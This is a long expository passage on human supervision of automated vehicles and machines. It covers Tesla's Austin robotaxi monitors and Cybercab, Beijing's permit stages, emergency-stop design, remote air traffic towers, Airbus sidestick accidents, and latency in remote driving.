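On September 1, 2025, Tesla added highways to the Austin service and moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips that used them, calling this a "self-imposed cautious first step". McDee (2025), in *Tesla Robotaxis in Austin get a driver in a legal sidestep*, and Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* both suspected another motive, because a new Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, took effect the same day. The law requires a company running cars without a human driver to show that its system qualifies as Level 4 or 5. The system must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state, such as parked at the roadside)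 by itself. Both articles argued that Tesla's cars counted as Level 2 with an employee behind the wheel and so avoided these requirements.

The legal explanation does not fit what Tesla did on its other trips, although the coincidence of dates is suspicious. Tesla moved the monitor only for trips that included a highway, and Understanding Robots reports that nearly all of its Texas cars still had a monitor in the passenger seat in January 2026. If the law had forced the change, Tesla would presumably have made it on every trip. Tesla's own reason is also consistent with the physics, since access to a steering wheel gives the monitor about a second more of useful time at 65 mph and almost none at 30 mph.

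On January 22, 2026, Musk announced rides "with no safety monitor in the car". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that "a few" cars would run this way, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported. A rider's video that day showed two black Teslas behind the robotaxi. The rider, Joe Tegtmeyer, guessed they were for "validation", and BGR noted that nobody had officially confirmed their purpose. Critics accused Tesla of moving the monitor to another car and advertising the empty seat. This criticism is fair as it applies to the announcement, because Musk had not mentioned the other cars.

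Six days later Musk told investors that the rides had gone without a chase car since "maybe yesterday", according to a machine transcript, AllMind's *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*. MarketBeat's summary of the call reports that he was going slowly to avoid injuries and serious accidents. Riders had trouble finding these cars. Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026) described a Tesla enthusiast who took 42 rides in Austin, all with a monitor. Tesla had around 30 robotaxis at the time, by Landymore's count. If three of those had been taking passengers without a monitor, and the app had assigned cars at random, the chance of 42 supervised rides in a row would have been about 1%. Probably either fewer than three cars were running without a monitor or those cars were not in regular service.

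A following crew can park behind a stalled robotaxi to shield it from traffic, and a crew member can get into a stalled Model Y and drive it away. But a crew driving two seconds behind at 30 mph can do little if a pedestrian steps out in front of the robotaxi, because the crew is 27 meters back and cannot see past the car. The arrangement also requires a second car and at least one employee for every taxi, so it costs more than keeping an operator in the robotaxi.

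Tesla removed the monitors on a larger scale in 2026, and by early September it had taken them out of most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin that month and in Dallas on November 19, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that by mid-November Cybercabs made up just over half of the 1,507 vehicles Tesla had registered for driverless operation in Texas.

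Tesla built the Cybercab only to drive itself. Its design is meant to lower building and running costs, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla 21 questions about how the car meets federal standards, including rules on manual controls. Tesla replied on October 30, and its answers remain confidential.

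A Cybercab rider's closest equivalent to a brake is a ceiling button that, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the rider to support. In September 2026, a Cybercab with a passenger aboard drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a curb at up to 3 mph. A month earlier, another drove into a water-filled pothole with a safety monitor aboard, who had even fewer means of intervening than the Austin monitors of 2025. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) lists both crashes. It also reports that where Tesla lacks driverless permits, it fits Cybercab prototypes with steering wheels and puts test drivers in them.

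Understanding Robots reads the expansion as a credible signal that Tesla believes in its software, and a car that nobody aboard can rescue is hard to dismiss as a show. Tesla's safety report covers 3.1 million miles driven between January 22 and October 18 with no employee aboard, and Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes the method. Tesla counted nobody injured by a robotaxi, and estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate suits these roads, human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing none. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists the estimate was only 0.52, so human drivers would have had about a 60% chance of causing none, and the zero is very weak evidence there.

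The comparison has weaknesses on both the human and machine sides. Tesla counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the first contact. The robotaxis did not drive on highways, and the median speed before impact across all 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla has reported to NHTSA was 1 mph. The figures also include trips on which remote staff helped, so they measure the software and those staff together.

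Tesla's service in California still has a safety driver in every car, so the state classes it with limousine companies, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). In December 2026, Tesla was running cars with someone at the wheel in San Jose and cars with no steering wheel in Dallas. State regulation accounts for much of the difference.

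### Beijing's stages and the back seat

Tesla mostly chose its own order in Texas, but in Beijing the authorities set the order. In 2021 they divided testing into three steps, with staff first in the driver's seat, then in the front passenger seat, and finally not in the car, according to China Daily's *Beijing Enters into Robotaxi Commercialization* (2023). In April 2022 the search company Baidu and the start-up Pony.ai received permission to leave the driver's seat empty, with an operator in the front passenger seat.

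That November the city allowed operators to sit in the back seat, a position its original plan had not included. Fan (2022), in *Beijing grants autonomous driving permits to robotaxis*, reported that the permits covered up to ten vehicles for each of the two companies in a 60-square-kilometer area of a southern suburb. By September 2023 the companies could charge for rides there with no staff inside. Baidu had already received permits for paid rides with no staff aboard in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, before Beijing let operators leave the front row.

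Beijing let robotaxis onto several expressways in September 2024 but required a safety officer in the driver's seat during those tests until January 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways* (2025). Both Beijing and Tesla put a person back in the driver's seat for higher speeds, although their cars were already running in town without a driver.

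The role of an operator in the back seat is unclear. The front headrests block part of their view, and they can't reach the pedals or steering wheel. Unless the company installs a stop button there, they can do about as much as a passenger in a three-second emergency.

When a problem lasts for minutes, an employee in the back seat is much more useful than the position suggests, because they can calm passengers, talk to the police, get out and look under the car, or climb into the driver's seat and move it. In Koopman's terms, this person is a responder who is already at the scene. Operating without one will bring new costs in California. Under a law signed in 2026, robotaxi companies must have local technicians to deal with crashes and blocked streets, and face fines if a car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan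 emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). The rules take effect in July 2028.

Putting the operator in the back seat lets a regulator test a vehicle without a supervisor while keeping a rescue crew on board. The trial only works if everybody understands that the operator is no longer supervising the driving. A city that relied on the back-seat operator to prevent collisions would be moving through its testing stages faster than it realized.

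### Is a stop button enough?

A monitor can reasonably sit in the passenger seat if a stop button is the only control they need. A stop button is enough when stopping ends the danger, the car is safe where it stops, and the monitor notices trouble as well as a driver would. These conditions usually hold when a pedestrian is ahead on a 25 mph street, but they are harder to meet elsewhere.

On a freeway, stopping often removes one danger and creates another. A stop button can prevent a collision with stationary traffic ahead if the monitor presses it early enough. It cannot steer a drifting car back into its lane, and it leaves the car standing where other drivers don't expect one. A driver who comes upon it at 65 mph needs about 100 meters to react and stop. In a construction zone, stopping is much better than driving on among road workers, but somebody then has to get the car out. In November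 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several cars entered active work zones, as Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reported.

At a junction, danger tends to come from the side, or from the front if the car is in the wrong lane, and the car may already be in its path. In the first days of the Austin service, a robotaxi hesitated at an intersection, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line, and the monitor did not intervene. The Autopian criticized the driving and suggested that light traffic might explain the lack of intervention. But the monitor's only control was a button that would have stopped the car facing oncoming traffic, so doing nothing may have been the better choice. Fortune (2025) quoted the author Ed Niedermeyer on a different car that braked hard after passing stopped police vehicles. He called its near-stops on public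 roads "downright unsafe", and an unneeded stop by a monitor would be no safer.

Three days after the launch, a robotaxi nearly collided with a delivery truck that was reversing into the same parking space. The monitor tapped a touchscreen button labeled "Stop In Lane", according to Futurism, and the car stopped at once. This only partly resolved the danger, because the car then stayed where it was while the truck kept coming. Aregay reports in *First Safety-Critical Tesla Robotaxi Intervention Captured on Video* that observers objected that a human driver would have backed out.

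Level crossings are the clearest test of the stop button, because stopping there can be exactly right or exactly wrong. *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025) describes an Austin robotaxi that tried to cross as a train approached in July 2025. The monitor stopped it until the train had passed, and needed only the button to do so.

If the car had stopped a few meters further on, it would have been in the train's path. A freight car is about 3.2 meters wide and a Model Y about 4.8 meters long, so the Model Y is in the train's way if it stops anywhere in the 8 meters between its nose entering the path and its tail leaving. At 30 mph, it will stop there if the monitor presses the button during a 0.6-second window that begins about a second before the car reaches the path. Pressing earlier stops the car short of the tracks, and pressing later lets it roll clear. At 10 mph the window lasts 1.8 seconds.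 A monitor cannot be expected to work this out with a train coming, whereas a driver with an accelerator can keep going.

Braking can be dangerous or useless when a car is on railroad tracks, as two incidents with privately owned Teslas illustrate. A Texas owner told Electrek (2026) that the car, driving itself, pushed through to the far side of the tracks and that "only then" did the owner hit the brakes. Braking earlier could have been fatal. In Pennsylvania, a Tesla turned onto the tracks and got stuck, and a train clipped it a few minutes after its three occupants had climbed out, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' May Fail To Stop At Railroad Crossings*. A stop button would not have helped because the car had already stopped.

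It is less clear whether a monitor notices hazards as well from the right-hand seat. The view ahead is nearly the same, and a person with a finger on a button has as much reason to watch as one with a foot over a brake. But a car's mirrors are set for the driver, and a monitor deciding whether to stop on a freeway needs to know what is behind. Sitting in the passenger seat also doesn't reduce the decline in vigilance that makes supervisors miss hazards from any seat. The button's limits are a stronger objection to the passenger seat than the view from it.

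A better button could solve some of this. The Cybercab's button signals the car to pull over, which suits a freeway better than stopping in the lane. But the software still chooses where to stop, and the software may be what has failed. Offering both options makes the monitor choose between them when there is no time to do so.

### Controls close to the danger

Makers of factory machinery dealt with many of the same placement questions earlier. The 2015 edition of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, calls for a stop device at each operator control station, unless a risk assessment shows it is unnecessary, and anywhere else the assessment finds a need. People must be able to reach each device directly, and hand-operated ones should normally be 0.6 to 1.7 meters above the floor. Under the standard, emergency stops may not be used in place of guards or other protection.

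It also has the principle that nobody should have to think through the consequences before pressing the button. Lathe designers can usually meet this requirement because a stopped lathe is harmless. A plain stop-in-lane button on a robotaxi cannot meet it, because at 30 mph, pressing the button is right 20 meters before the train's path but disastrous 10 meters before it.

Being near the controls can also mean being near the thing that does the injury. A worker who feeds metal into a power press is the person whose hands are at risk. One protection is a two-hand control, which closes the press only while the operator holds down two separate buttons. Letting go stops the press, but not instantly, and a fast hand could get into the die before the ram stops. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration therefore requires the buttons to be farther from the danger point than

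safety distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time

where 63 inches (1.6 meters) per second is an assumed hand speed. A press that takes 0.25 seconds to stop needs its buttons more than 15.75 inches (40 centimeters) away. If brake wear raises the stopping time to 0.35 seconds, the distance becomes about 22 inches, and buttons that someone bolted on at 16 inches are now too close. The international standard on the subject, ISO 13855, starts from the same speed for two-hand controls. Its 2010 edition generally added a further 250 millimeters, which would put the buttons of the first press 65 centimeters away. A new edition replaced it in 2024.

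This is the time budget again, measured as distance instead of time. Its great advantage over the robotaxi version is that the operator does not have to notice anything, because reaching toward the danger means letting go of the buttons, which triggers a stop.

Some jobs place a person inside the danger zone. For example, a technician may stand beside an industrial robot to teach it its movements, holding a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. In this mode the robot also moves at no more than 250 millimeters per second, so the arm needs at least two seconds to cover half a meter. Uber's 25 mph cap after the Tempe crash also gave operators more time to react.

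In a robotaxi, a switch of this kind would stop the car if the monitor fainted or fell asleep and let go. It would also stop the car in traffic whenever the monitor's hand slipped, so it suits only machines that are safe when stopped.

The two-hand rule protects press operators by moving the controls away from the danger. A car's mechanical controls are inside it, so a supervisor who wants to use them has to ride along and be exposed to any collision. Tesla's monitors in Austin shared that risk without having the pedals. When one of their cars got stuck in traffic on a left turn during a test ride by the investment firm Ark Invest, the monitor had to get out among the moving cars and walk around to the driver's seat.

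## What the operator can see and what the controls show

An operator needs visibility of the surroundings, the machine and the controls. Visibility of the surroundings means perceiving the road, runway or factory floor around the machine. Visibility of the machine means knowing what it has detected, what mode it is in and what it will do next. Visibility of the controls means knowing what each control does, what position it is in and who is using it. Tesla's monitors in Austin had a clear view of the street through the windshield, but that view didn't show whether the software had detected a cyclist ahead or which way the car was about to turn.

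An operator can see the surroundings without seeing what the system is doing or knowing who is in control. The Uber operator in Tempe could see the road whenever she looked up, but nothing showed her that the software kept changing how it classified the pedestrian. Two airline pilots sitting a meter apart, with the same instruments, can be unsure which of them is flying. Controls that are easy to see can also be easy to confuse. Airbus's safety magazine describes pilots of the A320 airliner pressing the wrong one of two adjacent, similar-looking buttons, one for a faster climb or descent and the other for the approach to landing.

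### Replacing a window with screens

Remote airport towers are a good place to study visibility of the surroundings. Cameras film the runways, and controllers watch the video in a room that can be many miles away. They do the same job and talk to pilots as before, so the main difference is that they watch a screen instead of looking out a window.

Werfelman (2015), in *Controlling Interests*, described a trial at Leesburg Executive Airport in Virginia. Controllers sat in a windowless room facing a half circle of more than a dozen video panels, which showed the airport and the surrounding sky in all directions. Some of the sensors were infrared, which can pick out a warm animal in the dark. The system also laid data over the picture, and labels of this kind save controllers from looking down at another display to identify aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers could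 also dim the sun's glare, and the cameras had wipers for rain.

Screens also lose information that a window provides. When a full circle of view is compressed into a half circle of panels, an aircraft shown directly to the controller's side is actually behind the camera. A screen can freeze, and a frozen picture of an empty runway looks the same as a live one. Controllers therefore need to see the state of the equipment as well as the airport. At Leesburg, a notice appeared if a panel was out of service.

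The hardest thing to replace is fine detail. How much of the airfield each pixel covers depends on how widely the designers spread the pixels:

width covered by one pixel = distance × angle covered by one pixel (in radians)

If 14 panels, each 1,080 pixels wide, share a full circle, each pixel covers about 0.024 degrees, or 0.83 meters at a distance of 2 kilometers. A person with good eyesight looking through a window can make out details of about 0.58 meters at that distance. By a common rule of thumb in imaging, a viewer needs about two pixels across an object to detect it and about eight to recognize it. The controllers could therefore detect an object 1.7 meters across and recognize one 6.7 meters across. At the far end of the runway, they could recognize a light aircraft but only just detect a deer.

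*Assessment of visual cues by tower controllers*, a paper from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, listed the few objects and events that controllers must see for safety. It similarly found that the best equipment of the time had enough resolution to detect them but not to recognize them.

Designers can get more detail by narrowing the field of view. Spreading the same 14 panels over half a circle would give 0.42 meters per pixel at 2 kilometers, which is finer than the naked eye can resolve, but the controllers would not see the other half. A separate camera that turns and zooms avoids this tradeoff, as long as the controller already has a reason to point it at the right place.

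Controllers also rely on motion. They can judge from how quickly a landing aircraft slows down whether it will clear the runway before the next one arrives. Processing such large pictures can lower the frame rate. An airliner touching down at 65 meters per second moves about 2 meters between pictures at 30 frames per second, but 65 meters at one frame per second, which makes its slowing much harder to judge. (Remote drivers also have to cope with a delayed picture, which matters more to them because they are steering.)

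Controllers seem to like remote tower screens. Those at Jersey Airport had expected to sit inside a three-dimensional replica of a tower, according to the airport's own account in International Airport Review, *Visualising the sky better at Jersey Airport’s remote air traffic control tower*. They were given a stitched picture on screens in front of them, which they could view without turning their heads, and they called it easy and intuitive. Jersey also had its controllers rate their workload in the remote and conventional towers and used a standard questionnaire on situation awareness. Such ratings can reveal a tiring or confusing display, but they are a poor way to find out what controllers missed, because a controller who never saw a deer will not lower the score for missing it.

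### Alerts that a person can feel

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also relies on the same two questionnaires, but studies how a machine's alerts should reach the person supervising it. An alert shows the supervisor part of the machine's state by passing on something the sensors or software have detected. The experiment compared alerts that people feel with a view that people watch.

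The participants were 18 students and researchers at Cranfield University in England, aged 24 to 35. Each monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten quiet seconds, a sound signaled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles approached from about 50 meters away. They could come from eight positions on the ground in the car task, and from 14 positions at three heights in the drone task. The participant then reported how many vehicles there were, where they came from and in what order.

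Participants did this with camera views on three large monitors, with a vibrating vest and the monitors off, and with both. The vest buzzed on the back to show the direction of each approaching vehicle. For drones, it also buzzed on the chest when one approached from above and on the belly when one approached from below.

After each trial the participants rated ten aspects of the situation from 1 to 10, and the researchers combined the ratings as

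situation awareness = understanding + attention available − demands of the situation

which gives a score between −23 and 67. They measured workload separately with a questionnaire that NASA developed.

| Average score | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Awareness, drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload, car | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
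| Workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

People felt less aware and reported a higher workload when watching the drone than when watching the other vehicle. Across both vehicles, they rated their awareness higher with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Workload hardly changed between displays. Only the vest and screens together clearly improved the part of the awareness score that measures understanding.

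Oddly, people who could see nothing felt more aware than people who could see everything. One explanation is that three buzzes are simpler to interpret than four camera feeds. Another is that the questionnaire measures confidence rather than awareness. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison which found that these self-ratings track confidence and self-assessed performance, while freezing the simulation and quizzing people tracks what they know. The participants' spoken reports could have settled the matter, but the paper gives no scores for their accuracy.

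The finding that the vest added no workload is also weaker than it looks. With 18 people, the experiment had less than a 40% chance of detecting a workload effect of the size it observed. A sound also came before every hazard, so nobody had to notice one unaided, which is the hard part of a supervisor's job.

The participants had no time limit for answering, but a drone flying at the simulated speed of 15 meters per second covers 50 meters in 3.3 seconds. Three one-second buzzes in a row take up 3 seconds of that.

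A vest's warnings are only as reliable as the system that triggers them. The simulation both launched the hazards and triggered the buzzes, so the vest's alerts were always accurate. Until just before the crash in Tempe, Uber's software predicted that the pedestrian would stay in the next lane, so a vest connected to it would probably not have buzzed. Alerts can usefully supplement a supervisor's own view of the road, but they are a poor replacement for it because they share the blind spots of the system the supervisor is there to check.

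### Two pilots and two sticks

Airliners have had two people at duplicate controls for decades, so they have the longest record of what happens when one operator cannot see what the other is doing. In many airliners, including Boeing's, the two pilots' control columns are linked, so if one pilot pulls back, the other's column moves back too. The monitoring pilot can see and feel every input.

Since the A320, Airbus has given each pilot a small sidestick on the outer side of the seat. The sticks send separate electronic signals to the flight computers, and moving one does not move the other. If both pilots move their sticks at once, the computers add the two signals, up to the maximum for a single stick, so full forward on one and full back on the other cancel out.

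Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The plane was flying through cloud at night, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

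The co-pilot on the right took over and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. At that height a climbing aircraft soon loses too much speed and stalls, meaning its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The co-pilot on the left was reading out fault messages and at first did not know that they were climbing. The BEA noted that one pilot cannot easily see the other's sidestick inputs, and that darkness and cloud made the aircraft's attitude harder to monitor.

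The left-hand co-pilot worked out from the instruments that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down a little, but not enough to stop the climb, and the left-hand co-pilot went back to looking for the fault. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The right-hand co-pilot applied full power and kept pulling back on the stick. At 92 seconds the left-hand co-pilot announced that he was taking control, but his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned seconds later, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

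Many commentators blamed the unlinked sidesticks. Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447*, on a website for professional pilots, argues that linked sticks would have revealed the contrary inputs. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* points to both the sidesticks and the co-pilots' confusion about who was flying. The argument for linked sticks is strongest for the first minute. The BEA thought that the left-hand co-pilot probably took the small drop of the nose as a sign that his colleague would finish the correction. A linked stick would have shown him that his colleague was still pulling back. It would have helped less after the stall began, because neither co-pilot ever mentioned a stall, and a pilot who does not know that the aircraft is stalled has less reason to object when a colleague pulls back.

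AirAsia 8501 is a clearer case because both pilots were using their sticks for most of the fall. The A320 crashed between Surabaya and Singapore on December 28, 2014, with 162 people aboard. The co-pilot was flying and the captain, in the left seat, was monitoring when an electrical interruption disconnected the autopilot and left the rudder slightly turned. The table uses recorder data from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

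| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Co-pilot | Captain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Does not touch the stick while the aircraft rolls 54 degrees to the left | Does not touch the stick |
| 9 | Pulls back and to the right | No input |
| 19 | Pulling back | Moves the stick for two seconds and says "level" |
| 31 | Pulls back further | Moves the stick for two seconds and says "pull down" |
| 33 | Stall warning sounds | Stall warning sounds |
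| 45 | Holds the stick fully back from here on | Starts using the stick and continues to the end |
| 49 | Still fully back | Presses the button that gives his stick priority, for two seconds |
| 119 | Still fully back | Presses the button for five seconds |
| 231 | Recording ends | Recording ends |

At about 28,000 feet, the captain's stick was 15 degrees forward and the co-pilot's was 16 degrees back. The computers added the two inputs, giving a command of one degree nose-up. The captain's input was almost exactly right, but the co-pilot's cancelled it, and the captain could not feel this through his stick. His spoken instructions made things worse. He repeated "pull down", which is contradictory because pulling the stick raises the nose, and the co-pilot mostly pulled.

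Airbus had provided two safeguards. If both sticks move at once, a synthetic voice announces "dual input" and two green lights come on in front of the pilots. A pilot can also hold down a button on the stick to cut out the other one, which turns on a red light in front of the colleague who has lost control. On AirAsia 8501 the voice never sounded because the stall warning overrode it. The captain held the button for only a few seconds, and a pilot has to hold it for more than 40 to lock the other stick out. He also never said "I have control", as the airline's procedures required. KNKT did not list the sidestick design among the contributing factors. It backed an earlier French recommendation for more training in how to take over an aircraft with unlinked sticks.

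The captain might not have recovered the aircraft even with sole control. After his first nose-down commands, his stick was mostly at neutral. Neither pilot had been trained on the A320 to recover from such an extreme attitude, because Airbus had written in its manual that the aircraft's built-in protections made such training unnecessary.

Defenders of independent sidesticks can fairly point out that pilots also make conflicting inputs on linked controls. BEA's *Dual inputs* says the problem was long thought peculiar to aircraft with independent sidesticks, but describes it on conventional aircraft too. Dubois's *Conflicting Crew Inputs Caused Air France 777 Incident, BEA Says* reports that opposing inputs caused a partial loss of control of a Boeing 777, which has linked columns, as it broke off a landing in Paris in April 2022. Most dual inputs do little harm. According to the BEA, a 2006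 Airbus analysis described accidental movements and brief corrections by the monitoring pilot, which generally have minor effects. Independent sticks also have an advantage if one pilot collapses onto the controls, because the other can disable that stick with a button instead of having to overpower it.

Airbus has used sidesticks in airliners since the late 1980s, and fatal accidents in them are rare. That record is good evidence that the whole aircraft is safe, but weaker evidence that its unlinked sticks are. In normal flight the computers prevent an A320 from stalling even if a pilot pulls all the way back, so an input the other pilot doesn't see usually does no damage. A fault had switched that protection off on both Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501. A fair test of unlinked sticks would count only flights on which the protection was missing and the two pilots disagreed, and there are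 few of those.

Linked columns let both pilots feel a disagreement at once, but the 777 incident shows that they do not make the pilots agree. Designers face the same choice about linking controls wherever two people can command one machine, and it is harder if the two consoles do not match.

### More information and more work

Every display added in response to accidents like these competes for the operator's attention with what is already there. That includes a display of the other stick's position or of the angle at which the wings meet the air, which the AirAsia pilots did not have.

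In the cockpit of Air France 447, an alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning starting. Fault messages appeared one after another, but none identified the speed readings as unreliable. The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The BEA could not rule out that they never took it in, and found that almost all the crews who had heard the warning in earlier incidents thought it surprising and irrelevant. The warning stopped when the aircraft was so deeply stalled that the computers rejected the speed readings as invalid. When the right-hand co-pilot at last lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to set off the alarm.

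Designers usually manage this competition by ranking alerts, so that the most urgent one silences the rest. This is how AirAsia 8501's crew lost their dual-input warning when they needed it. Alerting operators through another sense avoids some of the problem. Wang and colleagues cite the theory that tasks interfere less when they use different senses, which is a good reason to consider their vest despite the weak measurements. Linked control columns already work this way, because a pilot can feel a colleague pulling back however loud the cockpit is.

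An operator can also see an alert without understanding it. On AirAsia 8501, a cracked solder joint caused a fault in the unit that limits how far the rudder can move. A chime sounded, and a message on the screen named the failed system and gave the remedy, which was to switch two computers off and on again, one at a time. The crew did this and the fault cleared. It came back after 8 minutes 22 seconds, then after another 4 minutes 9 seconds, then after another 1 minute 55 seconds.

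After the fourth caution, the recorder shows a different pattern, which matches one from three days earlier, when an engineer had reset the computers' circuit breakers on the ground while the same captain was in the cockpit. KNKT concluded that the crew had probably done the same in the air. A pilot has to leave the seat to reach the breakers for one of the computers. The reset had been harmless on the ground, but in flight it disconnected the autopilot, switched off the stall protection and moved the rudder. Pushing the breakers back in did not restore the computers, because someone also had to press their buttons on the overhead panel.

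The crew could have left the fault alone. With both limiter units out, the rudder limit would have stayed where it was, and the rudder and autopilot would have kept working. Nine days earlier, crews on two flights of the same aircraft had dealt with the fault 22 times by following the instructions on the screen, and landed safely. A cockpit button could also silence a caution for the rest of the flight. KNKT found in a simulator that it worked for this caution, but the manual reserved it for false alarms. The airline's quick-reference handbook told pilots to "fully understand the consequences" before resetting other computers, but did not describe them. A pilot who had watched an engineer do a reset might well have felt qualified to do one too.

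KNKT recommended that Airbus consider giving crews a way to manage repeated cautions. For this fault, a short line on the screen saying that the flight could safely continue would have given the crew one less reason to touch the circuit breakers.

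## Supervising from a distance

The AirAsia pilots could reach every control and feel the aircraft move, even when they misunderstood what it was doing. A remote operator relies on a data link to receive all information about the system and to send every command, and how good that link must be depends on the job.

| Remote job | Video needed | Effect of delay | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
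| Supervising with a stop button | Continuous, from every vehicle watched | Uses up part of the time budget | Supervision ends, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Remote driving | Continuous and detailed, on all sides | Disturbs every correction | Nobody is driving |
| Answering the vehicle's questions | Brief, on request | Small, if the vehicle has stopped to wait | The vehicle waits longer |

A remote supervisor with a stop button loses a fixed amount of time to signal delay. In the Tempe crash, an operator in the car who first saw the pedestrian at the end of the curve would have had about 2.7 seconds to start braking. With a quarter-second delay in each direction, a remote supervisor would have had about 2.2 seconds. The lost half second matters, but it is smaller than the difference in response time between an alert supervisor and a bored one.

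Delay does more harm to a remote driver, who has to keep correcting the car's path. If the car drifts right, the driver steers left, but the video keeps showing the drift until the command reaches the car and new video comes back. A driver who reacts to the old video by steering further left will overshoot. At walking pace, the driver can make a small movement and wait for the video to catch up before moving again, but in moving traffic there is no time to do this.

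An assistant's delay matters least, because the car has usually stopped before it asks.

### From camera to screen and back

Suppose a child steps off the curb in front of a remotely driven car. The first delay comes from the camera. At 15 frames per second it takes a picture every 67 milliseconds, so on average 33 milliseconds pass before a frame shows the child. A computer in the car then compresses the frame, because raw video is too large for a mobile connection. The car transmits the frame by radio to a mast or roadside unit, which sends it on by cable to the operator's building. There another computer may hold it briefly so that late frames can arrive, then decompresses it, and it appears when the screen next refreshes.

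The operator can't start to notice the child until this point. When the operator brakes, the console reads the pedal and sends a message back over the network. The car's computer checks the message and passes it to the brakes.

Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, measured much of this chain in Modena, Italy. They drove a car around the city at about 30 km/h while it sent the same video over 5G and over short-range radio to roadside units. The 5G network typically added 18 to 20 milliseconds of delay and the roadside radio 2 to 3. In a laboratory, they pointed the camera at a flashing light and fixed a light sensor to the monitor where the flash appeared. Most flashes took 150 to 160 milliseconds to travel from camera to screen.

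The mobile network caused only about a tenth of the total video delay. Replacing 5G with roadside radio would save less than 20 milliseconds, so engineers could reduce the delay more by improving the camera, compression and screen.

Cauchi and colleagues conclude that a total delay of 162 to 178 milliseconds is workable for remote driving, although this exceeds the usual target of 100 to 150 milliseconds that they cite. Their total ends when the picture appears, so it excludes the time the operator takes to give a command and the time the command takes to reach the car.

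The link also has to be steady. On most of the Modena route, nearly all the video packets sent over 5G arrived, but in dense streets and at complex intersections the share sometimes fell to about 90%. Earlier research that Cauchi and colleagues cite found that people cope better with a small, constant delay than with one that varies a lot, presumably because drivers can learn to steer early by a fixed amount. Engineers can make a variable delay constant by holding faster frames back to match the slowest ones expected, but this increases the average delay.

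### What companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and the robotaxi and shuttle developers May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table adds the distance a vehicle travels during each delay.

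| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | 0.7 m | 1.7 m |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 | 1.1 m | 2.8 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 0.9 m | 2.2 m |
| Motional, vehicle to person | 300 | 1.3 m | 3.4 m |
| Motional, person to vehicle | 80 | 0.4 m | 0.9 m |
| May Mobility, usual | 100–140 | 0.4–0.6 m | 1.1–1.6 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 2.2 m | 5.6 m |
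| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 1.5 m | 3.7 m |
| Tesla and Aurora | Not given | | |

Motional's two figures probably differ so much because video is bulky and needs compressing, while an instruction is a few bytes.

Waymo reported an extra 100 milliseconds of delay for its overseas staff, who are in the Philippines. Distance accounts for at least 55 of those milliseconds, because light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond and the Philippines is roughly 11,000 kilometers from California. A car at 25 mph travels 1.1 meters in the extra 100 milliseconds, and Waymo's assistants are not steering, though Markey's office objects to overseas staff partly because of the delay.

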